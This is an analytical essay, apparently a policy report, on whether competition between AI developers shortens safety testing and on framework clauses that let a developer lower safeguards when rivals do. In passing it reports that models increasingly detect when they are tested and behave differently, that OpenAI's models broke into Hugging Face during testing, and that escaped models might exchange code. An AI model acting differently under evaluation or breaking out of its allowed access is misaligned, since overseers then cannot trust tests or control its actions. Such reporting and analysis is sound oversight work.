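B can respond to A's progress only after learning of it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that has agreed to pace could then race in secret. Once its rival finds out and starts racing too, both move at full speed, so the rival can't close the gap.

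A longer delay makes this lead larger and the temptation greater. With the numbers above, their formula implies that firms can keep pacing at a hazard of 5.5 percent a year only if the delay is at most about a year. At 7 percent, the delay can be almost five years. Above 10 percent, they can keep pacing whatever the delay, and below 5 percent they can't even with a very short one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

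Such a gap exists in practice. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses a METR chart to calculate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Brinton argues that the gap needlessly intensifies the race and that companies should use only publicly released models for their own research. The index does not measure delay in months, so it can't show whether the gap is too long for pacing.

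Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) disputes the assumption about danger for real AI models. If secret models are dangerous from the start, a firm that races in secret faces the danger before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But the firm also exposes its rival to a danger that the rival cannot see or respond to.

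Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, uses a random delay instead of a fixed one. Two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first falls further behind while its rival continues, unaware that it has stopped.

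Faster news about a rival does not always help if the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, two willing firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first and counting on a willing rival to follow is worthwhile only if news takes less than 0.6 units.

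### Why the models disagree about large catastrophes

In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe doesn't delay release, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a more dangerous technology can make firms slow down. This is partly because Tan increases the loss from a catastrophe, while Fudenberg and Koh increase its probability and fix the loss at all of a firm's future profits. But they also remark that firms would pace themselves more readily if they counted harm to others, so a larger loss can also encourage restraint in their model.

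A more important difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's leader can reduce the danger by holding back, at least until its rival catches up, and the rival may then slow down too. In Tan's model, holding back doesn't reduce the danger because the developer's rival will release an equally risky AI instead.

Whether developers rush or hold back also depends on which actions they can reverse. In Tan's model, the first release settles the race, so a developer that waits too long gets no second chance. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival does not cooperate, so it risks only part of its lead. However, firms may hold back even when they cannot reverse the decision. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, but a higher hazard still shortens the race when firms can see each other stop. The danger ends once both firms have stopped, and each firm's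 stop gives the other a reason to follow.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the danger remains after everyone has stopped. A higher hazard can then lengthen the race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect. Suppose a firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year, and each further unit of progress would permanently add 5 percentage points to the yearly hazard. If the hazard is already 10 percent a year, the firm continues only if another unit would raise its profits by more than 25 percent. If the hazard is already 40 percent, the gain only has to exceed 10 percent.

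Neither model fits every decision that AI companies make. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, which makes the release at least partly reversible, but it can't recall a model that others have downloaded. When B decides whether to drop two weeks of testing, it partly controls the danger from its own model, whatever A does. Tan's cancellation would apply to that choice only if B's model made no difference to the total danger.

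### How a follower can add risk without being dangerous

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. If B leads and A catches up without overtaking, A's progress adds no danger directly, but it can still increase the danger by giving B a reason to go further.

*Racing to Ruin* includes an example in which firms divide a growing market according to their capabilities. If A has made no progress, B stops at a capability of about 1.9, because it already has 87 percent of the market and would win few new customers by going further. If A keeps level with B, each has half the market and much more to gain from a small lead, and there is an equilibrium in which both continue to about 3.5. The hazard rate when they stop is 0.80 per unit of time, compared with 0.43 when A has made no progress. The rate is higher because competition with A has moved the frontier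 further, since A's models add nothing to the hazard at any given level of the frontier.

In practice, a close follower's models can be dangerous too. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could make restraint harder in one respect. If one firm stopped, the other would face a lower hazard and might therefore race for longer.

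## What the evidence shows about competition and testing

Economic models can't settle how a developer will react to a rival's gain, because their results depend on their assumptions. Evidence from real companies could, but a convincing case needs a rival's gain on a known date, a later change to the developer's plan, weaker testing or safeguards as a result, and some sign that the gain prompted the change. If developer B tested its model for four weeks after developer A released one, the case would also need evidence that B had planned six weeks, and a memo or a manager's account that connects the cut to A's release.

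No public episode clearly has all of these parts. OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in 2024 comes closest. Most of the other documented cases also involve OpenAI, but that may be because more of its employees have talked to journalists, so it doesn't show that OpenAI hurries more than other developers.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which can handle speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), citing anonymous current and former employees, reported that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google, which planned to preview a model with similar abilities. According to these employees, the safety teams had nine days for their assessment and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish it. The teams asked Mira Murati, then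 chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier releases at the request of safety teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

A Washington Post report from July 2024, which the Sun Journal republished, gives a similar account but puts the testing time at one week. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs the tests for catastrophic risk, called the timing "squeezed" but thought a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had started dry runs a few weeks earlier and had human evaluators in several cities ready to begin as soon as the model arrived. In April, the team and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company did not cut corners and would allow more time in future.

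Staff had to fit the tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into about a week, but GPT-4o also received longer testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers who tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, starting about ten weeks before the launch and finishing about six weeks after it.

Two lawsuits make stronger claims. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported on a suit by the family of Adam Raine, which alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up the deadline to compete with Google, making proper safety testing impossible. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and compressed months of testing into a single week. These are allegations, not findings. The second complaint also quotes an employee's remark about a launch party that the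 Washington Post had already published, so it is not fully independent of the Post's reporting.

It is disputed whether OpenAI's hurry to release GPT-4o caused it to miss a danger. Kahn and colleagues reported that the safety team had not entirely finished its tests at launch, although its preliminary view was that the model was safe. A researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion (the ability to change people's views). That would have meant a High rating, and OpenAI's rules at the time did not allow it to release a model rated High. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the correct rating was Medium. Longer testing might have stopped or delayed the release if the researcher was right, but if OpenAI was right, the hurry exhausted the staff and may not have changed the risk.

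The evidence that Google caused OpenAI's hurry is fairly good, since several people inside OpenAI described the motive. However, OpenAI says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. Google also hadn't released anything yet, so OpenAI was preempting an announcement it expected rather than reacting to a release. OpenAI might still have wanted to launch on 13 May if Google had held its conference without presenting its new model.

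Competition can also shorten preparation even when no rival has made a particular move. Kahn and colleagues reported that Altman pushed for the release of the next model, o1, in September 2024, over the objections of staff who thought it was not ready or not safe enough. According to their source, he mainly wanted to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee disputed this account and said the release demonstrated rigorous evaluations.

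### Earlier releases after DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that could work through problems step by step about as well as some of the best American models. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 in a post and added that "we will pull up some releases" (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*). Chief executives rarely say publicly that a rival's model has changed their company's schedule.

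But Altman did not say which releases OpenAI would bring forward, and the obvious candidate, o3-mini, probably wasn't one of them. It came out at the end of January, and BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* reports that OpenAI had said in December that it could be out by then. On 17 January, before R1 appeared, Altman thanked the outside safety testers and said that OpenAI had settled on a final version and expected to release it in about two weeks. *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI maintained afterwards that o3-mini had come out on its original schedule. R1 can hardly have shortened tests that were already over. The post is therefore good evidence that OpenAI intended to hurry, but not that it did less testing.

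The case of GPT-5.2 is similar. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to very good reviews, and on 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought the release forward in response to Google, probably to 9 December. The model came out on 11 December. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees had reportedly asked for a later date to give them time to improve it.

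OpenAI denied that the model was a response to Gemini 3. Its executives said they had worked on it for many months (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025). *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that the code red helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week. Executives also said that outside customers had been trying the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the memo.

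These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. A company can work on a model for many months and still release it two weeks early. Customers had already tried the model, which shows that it existed but not that its safety tests were complete. None of these reports gives the number of days OpenAI had planned for safety testing or the number it used. The employees who wanted a delay reportedly wanted to improve the model, which may have had nothing to do with safety.

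In the memo, Altman also told staff to delay projects on advertising and autonomous agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Agents carry their own risks, so Google's release may have postponed one danger while bringing another forward. The phrase "code red" is also weak evidence of how alarmed the company was. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that management had used it before whenever it wanted everyone to focus on one goal.

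### Testing time from GPT-4 to 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported a broader change at OpenAI, where staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the investigation cited eight people familiar with the matter. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on that investigation. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and less than a week for some later tests, and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless.

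According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. A one-week test of the same kind would have missed them.

The report is stronger evidence that testing time fell than that competition caused the fall, because it compares two periods between which a lot else changed. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No one in these accounts names a specific Google or Anthropic release after which OpenAI dropped a specific set of tests.

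### Evaluators in 2026

By summer 2026, outside evaluators were making similar complaints about the industry. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say they get far less time with a model before its release, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and it limits how many requests they can send, so they run out before they can complete a large evaluation.

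The evaluators don't link the shorter testing windows to particular releases, and competition is only one of their difficulties. Many models now score so highly on standard cybersecurity tests that the results no longer distinguish them. Harder tests cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, considered basing one on unpublished software flaws, but a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Evaluators would therefore learn less from each day of testing even if they had as many days as before.

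Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short testing windows and limited access partly to evaluators' weak bargaining position. Companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. If Chan is right, a legal right of access could give evaluators more time even if the race continued.

Some people inside the companies do blame the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards systems that would be hard or impossible to control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. These statements are good evidence of what insiders believe about the race, but neither describes a test that a company planned and then dropped.

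### When less time means more risk

The number of days measures effort, and testers with better tools could achieve as much in fewer days. But when the time drops from six months to one week, they would have to accomplish about 26 times as much each day to do the same amount of testing. That is possible for a fixed set of questions that a computer can put to the model and mark, but much less likely for experiments in which a person tries something, studies the result and thinks of something else to try. Automation therefore explains shorter testing for known dangers better than for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

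Smaller steps between models are another explanation. GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after GPT-5.1, and if a new model differs little from one that testers know well, they can build on their earlier work. But small steps add up quickly. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the score rose from 38.8 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December. GDPval does not measure dangerous abilities, but a developer that only compares each model with the previous one could miss how much its models have changed since the last thorough assessment.

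Companies may also test earlier, as OpenAI did when it gave outsiders unfinished versions of GPT-4o. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues for testing during training, because a capable model with bad goals could do harm before its release. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while the company was testing them. On this view, a short final test could be part of a better process that starts during training. However, the model may change after an early test. A former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to rely on tests of intermediate versions, while the company says these are almost identical to the final ones.

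To find out whether B's risk went up, an outsider would need to know which tests B planned, which it dropped and what the remaining ones could detect. Companies publish little or none of this. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, note that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and that other companies had published reports months late. A missing report makes a shortened test much harder to detect, though it doesn't mean that the company skipped the tests.

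### Releases that companies held back

Companies have also delayed releases when they could have gone ahead. OpenAI spent up to six months testing GPT-4, and Murati's earlier interventions delayed several other launches. Even with GPT-4o, the company initially held back some audio and video features to continue safety work on them. In 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic later paused the general release of new advanced models, although both had strong competitors.

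These cases show that developers don't always give in to competition, but not how often they resist it, because the record probably omits cases of both kinds. An angry employee or a lawsuit may expose a rushed release, while a manager's decision to add two weeks of testing rarely makes the news. But employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may not disclose that a company cut tests short.

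### A measured case from structural biology

The effect of competition is easier to measure in a field where every project receives a quality score. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Most of the credit goes to whoever publishes a structure first.

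Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein project looked before anyone had completed it. The more promising projects attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but with lower quality. The difficulty of working with important proteins doesn't seem to fully explain the lower quality. If it did, the link between a project's promise and lower quality should have been about as strong among scientists whose jobs make them less dependent on publishing first, but it was weaker.

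The study is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the AI episodes, because it includes a comparison group with less reason to hurry. Frontier developers have no such comparison group, and there is no agreed score for how well a company has tested a model. The incentives also differ, because someone else can later improve the less accurate structure that a rushed biologist produces, while a company that rushes may cause a catastrophe. Fear of a catastrophe could make the company more careful than the biologist. The study therefore makes it plausible that competition lowers the quality of hurried work, but it can't show how much competition shortens safety tests.

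### People in a race game

Experiments can also provide comparisons that company records lack. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited about 340 people online and matched them in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 2 or 2.4 points per round, depending on the rival's choice, compared with 0.6 or 1 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but players did not know when it would end.

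The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or both shared them in a tie. Anyone who won or tied then risked a setback, which wiped out all of that player's points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Suppose that a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player's average points are then:

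| Unsafe rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A player needs only one Unsafe round to take the whole prize from a cautious rival, so a little unsafe play is profitable even at the highest risk.

Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose Safe significantly more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in an earlier task, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

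The better-known results come from analyses that Domingos and Han had not planned. The strongest is that players tended to follow their rival. In the full statistical model, when the players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

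The result about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind instead of level raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would raise the probability from 50 to 57 percent in the same example. This effect was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out what players had done in the first round. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

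Domingos and Han also warn that these associations do not establish cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything earlier in the race. What looks like a reaction to the last round may be a reaction to the one before it. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can show how behaviour varied during a race but not how much more careful people would have been without a rival.

The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks. The setback could only affect players who won or tied, so someone who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe in every round and collect the higher payments at no risk. A company with the second-best model, by contrast, can still suffer a setback.

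### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models in the same game and compared them with Domingos and Han's human players. They recorded 60 player histories from each of seven models. The rates of Unsafe play in the first five rounds differed widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
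| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The remaining model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

Players can choose Unsafe at similar rates and still behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but hardly seemed to react to its rival. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent, although it chose Unsafe much less often.

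Claude Opus 5's figure was also high, at 43 percent, but misleading. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Because it played against a copy of itself, its rival did the same. Their moves matched because both depended on the risk, and neither needed to react to the other. Two AI companies that shorten their tests in the same season could likewise be responding to the same conditions and not to each other.

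Adding rivals did not steadily increase unsafe play. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. The payments also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't cleanly test the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about how a round changes the state of the race and 17 percent of questions about average payoffs. Wording also made a large difference. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised Unsafe play by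 51 to 98 percentage points in the models that were given both descriptions.

### From the game to companies

A manager who sees a rival take a shortcut may take one too, for the same reason players in the game did. But players learned after every round whether their rival had chosen Safe or Unsafe, and managers usually can't see a rival's shortcuts. B can see A's release date but not how many tests A dropped to meet it.

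Players also knew their exact risk and could harm only themselves. A company has to estimate its risk, partly by running the tests it is thinking of dropping, and its failures can hurt people who never agreed to take part. It also has a board, a reputation and regulators to consider. Each of these could make it more careful than a player who stands to lose some points, while a prize worth billions could make it less so. We therefore can't use the odds from the game to estimate how many weeks of testing B would drop after A's release.

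## Rules that let a developer lower safeguards when a rival does

Some developers' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. These developers set the rule in advance, whereas companies usually decide case by case whether to rush a release to beat a rival, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

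These clauses rely on the difference between absolute risk, which is the total amount of risk, and marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose that the chance of a major biological attack this year is 1.2 percent once B has released its new model. With invented figures for the alternatives, the same model could have any of these marginal risks:

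| Baseline | Chance of attack at the baseline | Marginal risk of B's model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.3% | 0.9 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 0.5% | 0.7 points |
| B's own previous model | 0.9% | 0.3 points |
| A's model, already released with weak safeguards | 1.1% | 0.1 points |

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), argues that marginal risk is a sensible measure in general, because catastrophes are so rare that absolute risk is very hard to estimate, while a comparison can be informative even without exact probabilities. But it objects to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

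Other industries rarely let a company lower its safeguards because a rival has. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they found is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

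A baseline can also stay fixed or move. OpenAI sets its High threshold for biology by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons refers to a world with only the best models of 2023. Both companies therefore judge whether a model is dangerous against a fixed date, but a clause about rivals introduces a moving baseline into their decision about how well to protect it.

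### The clauses of 2023 to 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from competitors' models.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause, which it kept in the May 2025 version. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press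 the US government to regulate. The clause did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the other developer.

OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but the April 2025 version does. It applies if OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to back up that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that, under this clause, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

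Both clauses can apply before a rival releases anything. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that develops one. Outsiders know least about unreleased models, so a company is most likely to misjudge its competitor in these cases.

OpenAI's framework also lets rivals' models influence ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. The framework does not require a public admission at this step. On a literal reading, a careless rival could make OpenAI's planned safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered them.

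Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on others across the field adopting similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision, which lets it secure a model less strictly if the model is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This is easier to defend than most uses of a rival as the baseline, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally good one is free to download. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also seems to let developers compare their models with open ones when deciding on security, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may do so for other safeguards.

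Meta, Microsoft and Amazon define their risk thresholds by comparison with what is already available. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download, and Amazon considers whether a model offers help beyond public research and existing tools. As public models improve, a new model may have to be more dangerous to count as adding anything. The company could then require fewer safeguards for an equally dangerous model without changing its policy.

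Meta's version is the most demanding. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". On a strict reading, if A and B have equally capable models, neither reaches the threshold, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a worker develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without that owner's mine, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

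### The rules in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect in February. It removed the clause about lowering required safeguards, along with much of the set of requirements to which that clause was an exception. According to GovAI, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The company now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

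Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still allows an argument from marginal risk but adds a procedure for it. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must explain itself in a report. The report must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

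An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are models that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments of that kind, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay if necessary.
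- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

In the appendix, Anthropic does not commit to delaying when a close competitor has weak safeguards. The second commitment requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so it does not apply if even one of them is careless. Anthropic's promises therefore still depend on its least careful competitor, though in a different way than under the 2024 clause. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and it did pause general releases in November 2026.

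These commitments may soon matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the automated-research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Anthropic may therefore not have a "highly capable" model yet, but the first commitment also covers a model it will develop imminently.

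OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which covers legal requirements in California and the European Union, has no clause about lowering safeguards in response to rivals. But it supplements the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify its newer training practices. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by early December, so the April 2025 clause apparently still applies.

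No developer appears to have publicly invoked any of these clauses. Anthropic's July policy describes a situation in which one developer pauses for safety while others press on without strong safeguards, and says this has not yet arisen. The policy's procedure for marginal risk also applies only when absolute risk is high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, at least in the area METR reviewed. OpenAI concluded in September that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber abilities, but announced stronger safeguards in *Path to Astra*.

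The lack of announcements is good evidence only where a company has promised to make them. If a developer decided that its model was below a threshold because it added little to what was already public, outsiders might not notice.

### The argument for lowering safeguards

Anthropic's old clause and OpenAI's current one rest on similar reasoning, which we can set out as three premises and a conclusion:

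1. A has an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.
2. Anyone whom B's safeguards stop can do the same harm with A's model, so B's extra safeguards prevent little harm.
3. Those safeguards are costly.
4. B may therefore lower them.

The third premise is partly true. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, which is a serious expense for a company with rivals. But Williams and colleagues point out that strong safeguards can also attract customers and staff, and prepare a company for future regulation. Lowering them also carries legal risk, because a company that recognised a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the harm.

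The second premise is the crux, and it fares differently for different kinds of harm.

The case for these rules is most plausible for deliberate misuse. If A's unprotected model is well known and easy to use, a terrorist whom B's model refuses can switch to A's. But some attackers may not know that A's model can help them, or may find it hard to run. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 70 get it from A's model while 30 keep trying B's. If B's safeguards stop 90 percent of those 30, then 73 people get help. If B relaxes its safeguards to stop only half, the total rises to 85. So B's safeguards still matter, though less than they would without A's model. Attackers may also gain from combining the two models, which Williams and colleagues think likely because different models have different strengths.

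The premise mostly fails for accidents, because the people harmed were not looking for a harmful model. If A's model gives dangerous health advice, B's users are no safer for it. Suppose A has 50 million users and its model seriously harms one in a million of them, while B has 200 million users and better safeguards, so its model seriously harms one in ten million. A's model then harms 50 people and B's harms 20. If B lowers its safeguards to A's level, its model harms 200 people, and the total rises from 70 to 250.

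Williams and colleagues' examples of accidents, such as bad health advice and "AI psychosis", are a stronger objection to the general idea than to OpenAI's clause. The clause covers only the framework's three tracked areas. The framework addresses severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so most harm to individual users falls outside it.

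Loss of control is a more serious problem for the clause, because one of OpenAI's three areas is AI that improves AI. The chance that A's model will escape its developer's control does not make B's model less likely to escape. Even if A's model had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, an independent 1 percent risk from B's would add half a percentage point to the total risk. B's contribution becomes negligible only if A's model is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might interact, for example by exchanging code, which would increase the combined danger.

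Anthropic's 2026 policy relies more on a different argument, that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. This argument can succeed even if B's safeguards do prevent harm, because the benefit of keeping a careful company at the frontier could outweigh the harm from dropping them. But it depends on B being more careful than its rivals. It is also a better reason for continuing to develop models than for dropping any particular safeguard, since a company that drops enough of them is no longer the careful one.

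### Judging a rival's model

To use OpenAI's clause correctly, a developer must establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues find serious difficulties with each judgment.

Developers struggle to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company judging a rival's model may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. Companies have sometimes worked together on evaluations, which helps, but a developer can't count on a rival's cooperation when it wants to declare that rival unsafe.

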